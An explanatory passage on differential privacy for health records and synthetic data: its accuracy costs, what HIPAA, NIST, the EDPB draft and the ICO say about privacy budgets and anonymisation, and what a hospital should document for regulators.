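Differential privacy may reduce accuracy considerably. In Chin-Cheong and colleagues' study of generated health records, which Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, the AUROC fell from 0.80 without differential privacy to 0.66 at ε = 1. Weakening the protection to ε = 10 raised it only to 0.68.

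### What regulators accept

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets an acceptable epsilon. Under HIPAA's Expert Determination method, an expert could use a differential privacy guarantee as evidence that the risk of identification is very small, but would still have to consider the data and the recipient.

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which covers common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST says the guidance should help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. That promise is too strong, because any epsilon above zero leaves some possibility of learning about a person.

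In Europe, the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation suggest comparing the inferences drawn with and without a person's record, which resembles differential privacy. However, a given epsilon does not by itself show that data meet the draft's No Inference criterion. The draft also notes that someone may be able to learn something new about an individual by querying synthetic data or prompting an AI model. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, observes that the draft does not say when to use differential privacy or synthetic data.

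The ICO says differential privacy can produce anonymous information if enough noise is added. It advises organisations to set the privacy budget case by case, considering how sensitive the data are, how many people they cover and how many queries to expect. Less noise may be enough if the data stay in a secure environment.

A hospital that relies on differential privacy should be able to show a regulator its epsilon and delta, whether they apply to each note or each patient, how much of the privacy budget earlier releases have used, and the results of attacks on the finished model. The EDPB says organisations should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified, so labelling a file "synthetic" does not settle its legal status.
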